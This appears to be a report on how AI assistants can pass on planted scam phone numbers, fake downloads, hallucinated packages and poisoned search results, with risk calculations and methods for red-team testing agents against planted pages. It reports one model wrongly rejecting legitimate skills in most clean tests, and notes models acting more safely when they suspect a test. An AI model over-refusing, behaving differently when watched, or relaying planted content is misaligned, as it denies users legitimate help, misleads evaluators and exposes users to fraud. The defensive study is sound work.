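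### Tracing a number, a download or a command

The best source is whoever decides the correct answer. An airline chooses its own phone numbers, so its contact page outweighs any number of other pages.

For the traveller who wants to change a flight, the assistant first finds the airline's domain, as it would for a login page. It then opens the contact page there and finds the number for the traveller's country. It should check that the airline wrote the text, since some companies host customer forums on their domains. Software should copy the digits from the page, because a model could get one wrong. The answer should name the page so the traveller can see where the number came from. If the airline offers only online support, the assistant should say so and stop looking for a number.

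If the assistant already has a phone number from a general search, it can compare it with the one on the company's contact page after putting both in the same format. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because travel agents and regional offices have their own numbers, but the assistant should give the official one. Similarly, if an email contains a warning, the assistant should find the contact details on the company's own site and ignore those in the email, because the sender chose them.

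To find a download, the assistant should start at the developer's own site and follow the link there, even if it leads to GitHub or an app store. Searching for the tool's name is riskier, because most victims of the cryptojacking campaign found the fake sites that way. The real developer of a small free tool can be hard to identify when attackers have copied the tool's name and design. An archived copy of an old manual or review that links to the developer helps, because an attacker can't easily change it.

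Some developers publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The assistant can calculate the checksum of the downloaded file and compare it with the published one. The published checksum has to come from the developer's site, because an attacker's page can list a checksum that matches the attacker's file. It also has to cover the whole download. In the cryptojacking campaign, the tool itself was genuine, so checking only that file would not have exposed the attack.

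Before passing on a command, the assistant should check the developer's documentation for the program or operating system and work out what each part of the command does. It should be especially careful with commands that download and run a script, or that contain encoded text hiding a web address. The command in the Huntress case did both. Some honest developers also offer one-line installers that download and run a script, so this alone doesn't prove an attack. The assistant can pass on such a command if it exactly matches the one in the developer's own documentation, including the address.

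Often the user doesn't need a command. The Mac user who wanted more disk space could have used macOS's built-in storage settings, which show what is taking up space and offer ways to remove it.

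## Deciding what to do and say when an item is not fully verified

Checks on packages, skills, web addresses and phone numbers can all be inconclusive. A small developer's download may have no outside page to confirm it, or a genuine package may be too new for anyone to have examined. The assistant still has to answer the user or finish the task, so its builder needs to decide in advance how it should treat an item that might be malicious.

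### Six possible responses

| Response | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relay the item | The remaining risk is small compared with the item's value | The user has no warning if the item is hostile |
| Relay it and state what was checked | Little is at stake, or the user can judge the rest | Users may skip the statement |
| Give a safer route | Another route reaches the same goal | It may be slower, or may not exist |
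| Ask the user | The user knows something the assistant can't look up | Users may agree without thinking if the assistant asks too often |
| Withhold the item | A mistake would cost far more than the item is worth | The user may search alone and find something worse |
| Stop the action | An agent is about to do something hard to undo | The task stays unfinished until somebody returns |

A safer alternative is often the best choice because it removes most of the risk while keeping most of the benefit. For example, a bank's home page is nearly as useful as a direct link to its login page, and the phone number on the back of a card is as useful as one found through a search.

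Asking the user helps only if they can answer. Users can say which of two projects they meant, or whether they were expecting an invoice, but they usually can't say whether an unfamiliar publisher is honest. Asking them about that leaves them with a problem the assistant failed to solve.

### A rule based on four quantities

The choice depends on the chance *p* that the item is hostile and on three dollar amounts: the user's loss *L* if it is hostile, the item's value *V* to the user if it is genuine, and the cost *c* of another check. We assume for now that the user acts on whatever the assistant provides and that the extra check is always right.

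| Choice | Average result for the user |
|---|---|
| Relay the item now | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* |
| Check, then relay it only if it is genuine | (1 − *p*)*V* − *c* |
| Withhold it | 0 |

Checking an item is better than relaying it immediately if the expected loss, *pL*, is greater than the effort of checking, *c*. If no useful check remains, relaying the item is better than withholding it only if *p* is less than *V*/(*V* + *L*).

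Suppose that one login link in 1,000 is malicious and that a user who follows a malicious link loses $2,000. The expected loss is $2 per link. A five-second check costs about 4 cents if the user's time is worth $30 an hour, and computing might add another cent. The assistant should therefore make the check, which would break even if only one link in 40,000 were malicious. Netcraft found that 0.28% of the links in its 2026 test of login questions were malicious, which is higher than the 0.1% assumed here.

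Real checks miss some attacks. A check that catches half of the hostile links saves $1 per link, which is still 20 times its cost. One that catches 1% saves only 2 cents and isn't worth the five seconds it takes. A lookup in a database of reported scams may be almost as useless for a domain registered this morning.

The rule can reject a link that is almost certainly safe. If a link saves the user $1 worth of effort but could lose them $2,000, and the assistant can't check it further, the highest acceptable risk is about 1 in 2,000. A link with a risk of 1 in 1,000 fails, because the user would lose about $1 on average by following it.

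Withholding a link has a value of zero only if the user then gives up. Many people would search for the page themselves. If a search had a 0.3% chance of leading to a hostile page, refusing to give a link with a 0.1% chance of being hostile would triple the risk for a user who then searched. This is a strong reason for the assistant to offer a safer route whenever it withholds something.

The risk for a particular item can also differ greatly from the average. Suppose the assistant learns that a login page's domain is three weeks old, and that domains this new are 50 times as common among hostile login pages as among genuine ones. The odds that the page is hostile rise from 1:999 to 50:999, so the probability rises from 0.1% to about 4.8%. The expected loss is now about $95, which would justify a much longer investigation.

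A builder has to count the user's loss in *L*, even if the company would never have to pay it. A company that counted only its own costs would include the cent of computing but leave out the user's $2 loss. Over a million such links, the checks would cost $50,000, most of it in users' time, and the hostile ones would cost users $2 million.

### Stricter limits for passwords and installations

The same rule gives very different limits for different actions. The amounts below are only illustrations.

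| What the assistant helps the user do | Assumed value | Assumed loss | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a quoted opinion with its source named | $0.50 | $5 | About 1 in 11 |
| Open a page to read it | $0.50 | $50 | About 1 in 100 |
| Enter a password on a page | $1 | $2,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Install software on a work computer | $5 | $20,000 | About 1 in 4,000 |

Malicious links and packages leave less time to correct a mistake than a dubious quotation, which a reader can compare with other sources before acting on it and reconsider later. A stolen password may be used within minutes, and malware in a package can run during installation. The losses can also spread, because a thief with one employee's keys may reach the whole company's systems. Attackers also put more effort into pages that collect passwords than into pages of opinions, so attacks tend to be most likely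 where the losses would be largest.

No assistant can tell a risk of 1 in 2,000 from a risk of 1 in 4,000, so a builder should use the calculation to set fixed requirements for each kind of action. For instance, the assistant might quote any relevant page as long as it names the source, but link to a login page only if it has confirmed the organisation's domain. Isolation lowers *L* for installations, because a malicious package can do much less damage if the agent tries it out in a container that holds no passwords.

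Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but its guidance for its Claude models supports fixed requirements here. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that firm rules make most sense when errors could do serious harm, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply to installing software from a stranger. The models that Schlichtkrull tested accepted most of the deceptive documents, so their judgement was not robust.

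### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution tells Claude to treat instructions in search results, documents and tool outputs as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but act on what the user wants. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites".

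The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives more detailed rules (OpenAI, 2025). Quoted text, attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default. The model should ignore instructions in them that are unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask about those that the user might have intended but that could do serious harm. In other cases it should make its best guess and point out the uncertainty prominently. OpenAI adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all".

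OpenAI makes an exception for material that the user implicitly wants the model to follow. When a user asks for a change to a program, for example, it expects the model to follow the instructions in the project's README file. This is sensible in the right repository, but if the agent has guessed the owner's name wrong and downloaded an attacker's copy, the exception gives some authority to the attacker's README. The limit on serious side effects should still stop the worst instructions, if the model recognises them.

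OpenAI's rule on confirmations has a similar weakness. Under the rule, a model doesn't need to pause before a step that is logically necessary for the user's request. If someone asks for a package by name, installing it is necessary, but the package with that name may not be the one they meant. OpenAI also tells models to judge the trustworthiness of a tool and of whoever is at the other end. Builders should have the assistant apply that instruction first, to work out which package is right, and then use the rule on confirmations to decide whether to ask.

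Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft that concentrates on human control of advanced AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company intends the code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, so the draft does little to explain how today's Copilot treats an unverified link.

Published rules describe how models are meant to behave, but models don't always follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

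### Obeying a page and believing it

Anthropic and OpenAI are much more specific about false instructions than about false facts. A page that lists a scammer's phone number as an airline's contains no instruction, so a rule against obeying web pages doesn't apply to it. Anthropic's call for scepticism does apply, but Anthropic doesn't explain how to recognise an unreliable source. One of the fake numbers described earlier was in a PDF on a university's website, and few people would call such a site low-quality.

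Two of OpenAI's more relevant examples involve content that looks suspicious. In one, the model looks up a tax credit and finds a page with instructions for people to put their social security number into a web address. The model should keep searching and direct the user to official resources. In the other, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal site, which an attacker has altered. The model should stop and ask, because the instructions include turning off two-factor authentication. But a scammer's phone number looks like any other phone number, so a model that acts only on suspicious signs will pass it on.

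OpenAI's advice on expressing uncertainty has a related gap. Models should mention uncertainty whenever it would or should change what the user does, and more explicitly when more is at stake. The October 2025 version lists five causes of uncertainty:

- limits to the model's knowledge or reasoning
- outdated information
- unclear requests
- questions that nobody can answer
- predictions

A planted source is not on the list, though one of the suggested phrases is "If my sources are correct".

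The same version ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is reasonable, but it isn't enough for choosing a response when the answer might be wrong. That also requires some estimate of the risk and the stakes. With a possible loss of $2,000, the gap between no answer and a hedged wrong answer is far larger than the gap between a confident right answer and a hedged right one.

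OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the rules, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification could help when a user wrongly assumes, for example, that an online-only shop has a phone line.

A builder can partly close the gap by adding an instruction that a page can't confirm its own claims about who published it. If an item could cause the user to lose money or access, confirmation has to come from a source the publisher doesn't control. Software should enforce this where possible, because a model can fail to follow a written instruction.

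### Links, approvals and blocks in current products

Products mostly handle unverified items by showing the source, asking for approval or blocking the item. According to Microsoft's transparency note, when Copilot searches, it bases its answers on "existing, high-ranking content from the web" and lists links to the pages it used below the text. A careful user can follow these links to trace a claim. But search poisoning aims to make malicious pages rank highly, so a linked source doesn't show that anyone has verified the claim.

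An assistant should display the registrable domain beside a link so that the user can see where it leads without opening it. The link's text can name a bank while the address belongs to somebody else. When the assistant gives a phone number, it should name the page where it found the number in the same sentence.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant asking for approval should state what information it will send, who will receive it, and whether the recipient seems trustworthy or the request unusual. This is much better than showing a box with only the choice of whether to continue, because it tells the user what to look for.

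Approval has limits even when the user reads the request. OpenAI's *Release notes* for its shopping feature warn that approving a purchase doesn't confirm the order, and tell users to check the merchant's confirmation. Approval also doesn't show that the merchant is genuine, because the user is relying on what the agent displays, and an agent deceived by a fake shop will display the fake shop's details.

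Blocking requires no decision from the user, so blocks such as OpenClaw's on known malicious skills and npm 12's on installation scripts work even when the user is tired or in a hurry. Blocking suits items known to be bad and actions that users rarely need, but blocking everything uncertain would stop a lot of legitimate work.

### What people do with links and warnings

People seldom open the sources of an AI answer. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without. Most searches are about harmless subjects, and people may be more careful when looking for a bank's number than for a recipe. But so few people open any source that a builder shouldn't count on users to catch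 a planted one.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. These warnings replaced the page and required a decision. A cautious sentence in a chat answer does neither, so it would probably have much less effect.

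The type of warning also mattered a lot in the same study. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, compared with about a third for Firefox users. Differences in how the two browsers' warnings were designed probably explain part of the gap. People may also have learned that certificate problems often come from careless administrators of honest sites. Browsers have changed a lot since 2013, so the exact figures no longer apply, but if an assistant attaches a warning to every link, users will probably learn that the warnings often appear on harmless links.

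Approving requests can become a habit too. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that repeated requests to approve trivial actions could lead users to approve everything automatically. It gives no figures, but even Eriksen, a security researcher, admitted to this habit. Builders should therefore request approval only for the few decisions where the user's answer could change the outcome.

### Whether checking makes assistants slow and timid

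Some people object that checking everything will make an assistant slow and make it refuse reasonable requests whenever a check fails. Delay is the smaller problem, because most answers contain no link, command or phone number that could hurt anyone, and software can check the rest while the model is still writing. A registry lookup takes one request, and the builder can save the results for popular items. By the rule above, the assistant should also skip a check when the burden of running it outweighs the harm it is likely to prevent.

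Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that the risks of excess caution are as real as the risks of harm. Small businesses, new projects and volunteers' software are the hardest to verify, so an assistant that refused every unconfirmed item would favour large companies and might send users to a worse source. This is a good argument against refusing by default, but it doesn't justify passing on unchecked items, because an assistant can withhold one link and still solve the user's problem.

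Developers can check whether an assistant is too cautious by recording how often it withholds an item that later proves genuine, and whether it offered the user an alternative.

### Whether warnings just hand the work to the user

The opposite objection is that disclaimers let an assistant relay anything and leave the user to do the checking. This objection is largely right, because a sentence such as "always verify links before clicking" doesn't make the link any safer or tell the user what the assistant checked or how to check the rest.

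The earlier example shows why most users would ignore the disclaimer. A user who spends five minutes on the check, at $30 an hour, gives up $2.50 worth of time to avoid an expected loss of $2, so ignoring the disclaimer is reasonable for each user. Somebody should still make the check, and the assistant is the right one to do it because its check costs only 5 cents, about a fiftieth as much.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI* design guidance recommends reducing blind trust and letting users verify an answer's sources and accuracy. This is a good goal as long as the product has already done the checks that software can do. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Training a model to attach a disclaimer to every link could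 plausibly have the same effect.

A useful statement tells the user what the assistant checked and what the result means for them. For example, "The airline's contact page lists this number" gives the user a reason to trust the number, while "I found this number only in a directory, so don't give card details to whoever answers" tells them what to avoid. The statement should come before the link or command, because some users will copy a command before they finish reading the answer.

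### Two answers to the same request

Suppose somebody asks for the driver for an old scanner, the software that lets a computer operate it. The manufacturer's support page no longer lists the scanner. A search finds the driver on another site, which has no visible connection to the manufacturer and no malware reports. A poor answer would be:

> You can download the driver here. Please be careful when downloading files from the internet, and make sure your antivirus software is up to date.

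This answer hides the most important fact, that the manufacturer doesn't offer the file. The warning would fit any download, so it gives the user no reason to treat this one differently. An antivirus program may also miss new malware.

Refusing to help with any download would be nearly as bad, since the user would probably search for the driver and find the same site. A better answer would be:

> The manufacturer no longer offers a driver for this scanner. I found a copy on another site, but I couldn't connect that site to the manufacturer, so I haven't linked to it. You may not need the driver, because your computer's built-in software can run many older scanners. You can try connecting the scanner and adding it in your system settings. If that doesn't work, the manufacturer's support team, which you can reach through example.com, may still have the original file.

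In this answer, the assistant says what it looked for and what it couldn't confirm, without accusing the other site of anything. It gives the user something to try immediately and doesn't leave them to investigate on their own.

If the built-in software fails and the manufacturer has deleted the file, the unconfirmed copy may be the only one left. The user might then accept the risk of using it on a spare computer that holds no passwords or private files. The assistant could reasonably help with that, because the user would risk only having to wipe the machine.

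## Testing whether an assistant checks before it relays

To find out how an assistant behaves, a builder has to give it hostile items and record what it does. The assistant may rarely follow its rules for unverified items, even if they are sensible. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten search agents for shopping advice and planted web pages that praised made-up brands. Under ordinary instructions, the agents looked for independent evidence about a made-up brand in only about 2% of the runs in which they encountered one.

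### Building a test case

To test whether an assistant will pass on a scammer's phone number, a tester can set up a simulated web with a bank's own contact page, some ordinary pages and one directory that lists a false number. The tester then asks something a real user might ask, such as how to report a lost card to that bank. The request shouldn't mention scams, because that would prompt the assistant to look for them. To test packages, the tester can add a hostile one to a private copy of the registry. Wang and colleagues tested coding agents this way, with ten packages of their own on a local mirror of PyPI. Skills could be tested the same way with a private copy of a marketplace.

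Many testers save real search results and add a false page, which keeps the test close to ordinary use. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) instead generated worlds of invented companies and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. People using the same search tool on a small sample of the questions got 93% right even with a false article at the top of the results, so the questions were answerable.

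The false item in a test must be capable of causing harm, or an assistant will pass even if it checks nothing. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept a test case only if a weak model failed with the false page present and did not fail without it. This removes useless cases but also raises the measured failure rate, because every remaining case has already fooled a model.

The tester runs each request several times with the false item and several times without it. The runs without it show whether the assistant is useful and whether the false item caused the errors in the other runs.

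For each run, the tester saves the answer, the searches, the pages opened, the commands run and the final state of the machine, because the answer alone can be misleading. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested coding agents on projects whose setup instructions contained wrong package names. Agents tried to install a wrong package in 91 runs, and in 68 of those they pointed out the problem afterwards. Bagmar and Saraf rightly count all 91 as failures, because a warning after installation comes too late.

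### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Relay rate | Share of runs in which the assistant passed on the hostile item or acted on it | Refusals of everything |
| Check rate | Share of runs with a relevant check before the answer or action | Checks that changed nothing |
| Detection rate | Share of runs in which the assistant withheld the item and warned about it | Vague suspicion that happened to be right |
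| False-alarm rate | Share of genuine items that the assistant rejected | Too few genuine items to measure a low rate |
| Usefulness | Share of clean requests that the assistant completed correctly | Requests that were too easy |

The first three measures should cover only runs where the assistant saw the hostile item, because an assistant that never saw it did not resist it. The relay and detection rates may not add up to 100%, since an assistant can also run out of steps or stop for an unrelated reason.

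A check should count only if the assistant looks for evidence that the item's publisher doesn't control. Bi and colleagues counted a check only when the agent searched for the brand specifically and then opened a new page from outside the planted set. Adding a cautionary instruction raised the check rate from about 2% to 17%. The rate was the same whether the planted pages made bare claims or supported them with invented ratings and certificates, but the agents recommended the made-up brand more often when the claims had invented support (39% of runs, compared with 29% for bare claims).

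A low relay rate isn't enough to show that an assistant checks before it relays. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked two models to recommend OpenClaw skills for ten sensitive tasks. When the search results contained pages promoting a fabricated skill, GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install that skill in all ten cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. With clean search results, however, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten requests well, while Claude gave no useful answer to any of them and in eight wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills altogether.

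### The same model in different products

Testing a model alone can give misleading results about a product that uses it, because the same model can behave differently in different products. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, a project's instructions pointed to an untrusted registry on the user's own machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caught this in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal. When the registry was at an outside web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, where it caught the problem in all 10 runs, than in Claude Code, where it caught it in none of 10.

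Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code pausing for approval before it runs a command, and the second to Copilot's security instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but they changed the whole product at once, so the experiment can't show which part caused the difference.

Failure rates also depend on how a product searches. In Dong and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of runs when it was just given the search results, 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and 57.4% in a research system that planned several rounds of searching. Much of the benefit came from searching more. With a limit of nine searches, an agent failed 74% of the time when it could choose when to stop and 37% when it had to use all nine. Requiring the agent to keep searching seemed to help similarly with finding the right repository.

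### Search agents and false pages

The studies of 2025 models are now mainly of historical interest. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models on 300 cases, adding one false page to five real search results. Failure rates ranged from 4.6% for the safest set-up, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, to the 90.5% reported above. False information generally did more damage than planted instructions. Shah and Ozgur found that placing one false article at the top of the first search's results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. GPT-5 could have kept searching, but it averaged 6.6 tool calls, compared with 6.5 without the false article.

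Newer models still fail often, but their ranking depends heavily on the test. Chen, Ren and colleagues gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with six kinds of planted content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with no failures, and Gemini 3 Flash did worst, failing 31.4% of the time. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on 225 products, replacing the main brand in the top three search results with an invented one. Gemini 3 Flash did best, recommending the invented brand 13.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

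The planted pages probably explain the difference. Chen, Ren and colleagues used newly written pages, which Claude often flagged as coordinated, and their agents could search again. Luo and Chen changed only the brand name in real pages and gave the models nothing else to consult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of their 12 models to do better when the pages were entirely synthetic. Its perfect score in the first test may therefore mean that it recognises a certain style of fake page, so a tester should use several styles.

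Bi and colleagues have the most recent results for search agents, from September 2026. The table shows how often agents recommended a made-up brand after coming across it.

| Model | Bare claims, % | Invented support, % | Bare claims with cautionary instruction, % | Invented support with cautionary instruction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
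| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |

Each percentage seems to come from about 60 runs, so small differences mean little. The instruction clearly helped Kimi K3 but made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all ten models, it added 1.8 searches or page visits per question, raised token use by about a quarter, and made the answers slightly less useful.

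In Luo and Chen's test, a similar instruction to be sceptical raised the average failure rate by 10.5 percentage points. The models could not look for more evidence, which may explain why the instruction didn't help. The scoring may also have contributed, because it counted any answer that named the invented brand as a failure. Luo and Chen confirmed that nearly all such answers in the main test were recommendations, but a model told to be sceptical might name a brand to warn about it.

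### Which sources models believe

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

Chen, Ren and colleagues found that copies of one source had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but planted pages that seemed to come from different kinds of source raised its failure rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The two experiments gave different results for plain repetition, perhaps because they used different models and tasks. Both suggest that a test with only one false page will miss some failures, so some cases should include several pages that share a hidden origin.

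### Browsing agents on scam sites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shop and fill in forms for users. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment schemes and phishing pages, and 53 legitimate sites for comparison. In the table, "deceived" means that the agent paid or took whatever other final step the scam required. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers asked whether each site was a scam.

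| Model | Deceived, % | Stopped and warned, % | Completed legitimate tasks, % | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 79 | 94 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 79 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18 | 81 | 100 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 76 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 72 | 96 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35 | 65 | 100 | 6 |

The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the runs in which a site deceived the agents, they had already noted a specific risk, such as a deposit that went to a private individual. Those that gave a reason for continuing mostly cited the user's request, as if asking for a rental booking meant accepting any terms the site added.

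When asked directly, the models recognised 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. Testing an agent by asking "Is this a scam?" will therefore make it look much safer than it is. A one-sentence warning in the user's request that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points across three models and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. The benefit outweighs the loss, but the warning also reveals to the agent what is being tested.

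Real scam sites may deceive agents more often than these test sites did, because Wu and colleagues made sure each test site showed a sign of fraud before the final step. They had to add that sign themselves for about half the sites. Many real scam shops look normal until the goods fail to arrive.

### What a run of successes proves

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score came from 264 attack cases. If an assistant's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is the rate that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

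| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 264 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A builder who wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number rises to about 4,700.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. The 264 cases came from 44 questions with six attacks each. If a model that resists one attack on a question always resists the other five, the test contains only 44 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 6.6%. Repeating the same request with little randomness in the model's settings adds even less information, so new questions improve the estimate more than repeated runs of old ones.

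The failure rate in such a test also differs from the rate users will experience, because the tester plants a hostile item every time. If one real request in 1,000 leads to a hostile item and the assistant relays 20% of those items, it will relay a hostile item in one request out of 5,000.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose an assistant checks 10,000 links, of which 50 are malicious. Its checker flags 95% of the malicious links and 2% of the safe ones.

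| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile links | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Good links | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |

The checker flags about 247 links, and 47.5 of them are hostile, so about one warning in five is correct. Catching every hostile link would barely change this. Reducing the share of good links it wrongly flags from 2% to 0.5% would make about half the warnings correct.

The same checker would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of good and hostile links, where 98% of its warnings would be right. A tester should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately and recalculate the share of correct warnings for the mix of links that users get.

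Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many genuine items. Two models in Wu and colleagues' test raised no false alarms on 53 legitimate sites, but their true rate could still be 5.5%. At that rate, only about 8% of the warnings in the example would be right.

A builder can make a larger share of warnings correct by having a second checker examine only the links that the first one flags. If the second checker is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the two together flag about 45 hostile links and 4 good ones. They miss about 5 hostile links, compared with 2.5 for the first checker alone. In practice, both checkers may make the same mistakes, for instance by distrusting every new business.

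Some defences raise far more false alarms. Luo and Chen tried removing any recommended brand that appeared in fewer than four of the ten retrieved pages. This caught 90% of the invented brands but also removed 52–73% of the legitimate recommendations, depending on the model.

### How a test can mislead

**The model recognises the test.** *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other runs. Scenarios that look artificial may also be easier, so suspicion may not explain the whole gap. Reading the reasoning won't catch every case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. Wu and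 colleagues told their agents that payments were real and irreversible, which changed the deception rate by only one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring, though the agents may not have believed the payments were real. A tester can make the simulated sites more realistic and compare the results with a sample of real use.

A test can make an assistant look more careful than it is if the planted items are too obvious. Dong and colleagues' filter caught 44.2% of unreliable pages, mostly because the pages were barely disguised. Bagmar and Saraf's agents caught obvious misspellings of package names almost every time, but some would have passed a test with only those misspellings despite often missing names that differed from the real one only in a hyphen or dot.

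A tester who reaches a model through its programming interface may leave out the search tool that the product normally has, as Netcraft did in its first login test. An assistant may also fail to use search when it is available. When Wu and colleagues told two agents that they could consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

**Search results and package registries change between runs.** A package that is missing in one run may exist in the next, so Churilov repeated every lookup. Dong and colleagues saved their search results and reused them for every model. A planted page can also carry over into the next run, so Shah and Ozgur removed theirs after each run.

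Many studies use a language model to judge the answers, and its scores can be wrong. Chen, Ren and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to write the planted pages, take the test and judge the results, though a model from another company agreed with its judgments on a sample. It is safer to score actions from records, such as the list of installed packages, and to have people check a sample of the rest, as Wu and colleagues did.

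### Protecting people outside the test

The planted items should never reach the public web. Luo and Chen point out that seeding invented brands there would mislead real users, and that researchers couldn't undo it once search engines had indexed the pages. Using an unclaimed package name from a public registry is also risky, because a stranger could register it during the test. The tester should use a private registry, web addresses with endings reserved for testing, and invented brands that don't match real ones.

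The agent should run on an isolated machine with invented personal details, simulated payments and no real passwords. The tester should block connections to anything outside the simulation and confirm that the block works before the first run, because an agent that treats a purchase or installation as real will try to complete it.

Publishing the results raises another problem, since attackers can also learn from a good collection of planted pages. Chen, Ren and colleagues publish their code, questions and scores but share the attack documents only with people who agree not to use them on the live web. Shah and Ozgur withhold most of their generated articles. Withholding this material makes the studies harder to repeat, but other testers can write their own false pages from a description of the method. If a test reveals an unclaimed name that models keep producing, the tester should tell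 the registry privately and leave the name out of the published results.

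## Who is responsible when an assistant relays an attack

Someone who registers an invented package name to spread malware, or plants a scammer's phone number, is responsible for the resulting harm, even if the assistant relayed it without any checks. But attackers are hard to find, often live abroad, and rarely have money that a court can seize. Victims therefore ask who else could have prevented the harm. More than one company may have had a duty to prevent it, even though the attacker is also responsible.

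The assistant can't be held responsible. In the summer of 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on who "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law when an AI agent does the work. According to the blog Techdirt, the court held that a person does, but it is hard to determine which person.

### What each party could have done

| Party | What it can know beforehand | What it can prevent | Main cost |
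|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Which names its model tends to invent | Some invented names, through training | Retraining, possibly with weaker coding skills |
| Application maker | Whether its product checks before it acts | Most downloads from invented addresses | A short delay for users |
| Registry or code host | Who registered a name, and when | Registration of the most common invented names | Honest people can't use those names |
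| Skill marketplace | What a skill contains and who has reported it | Known malware | Reviewers' time and false alarms |
| Search engine | Whether one phone number appears under many companies' names | The spread of a planted page | Some honest pages rank lower |
| Business that deploys the assistant | What the assistant can access | Much of the damage after a deception | Slower work |
| User | What they meant to ask for | Mix-ups between similar items | Minutes for each answer |

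The application maker is usually in the best position to act, because its software handles the request and can block the action. A model developer can measure which names its model invents, but it can't know who will later register them. A search engine may have better evidence than the assistant about planted phone numbers, since it can detect the same number on support pages for 14 airlines. Only the business that deploys an agent can decide whether to give it the company's passwords.

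Some companies have several of these roles. Google trains Gemini, runs the search engine and publishes AI Overviews, so it can't easily blame a supplier when an overview shows a scammer's phone number.

### Ten replies to one report

HalluSquatting means registering the repository owner names and skill names that models tend to invent. It involves almost every party in the table. Spira and colleagues reported it to the companies concerned and published their replies, all from 2026.

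| Who replied | Date | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | No security risk in GitHub itself; the risk comes from how agents behave |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards |
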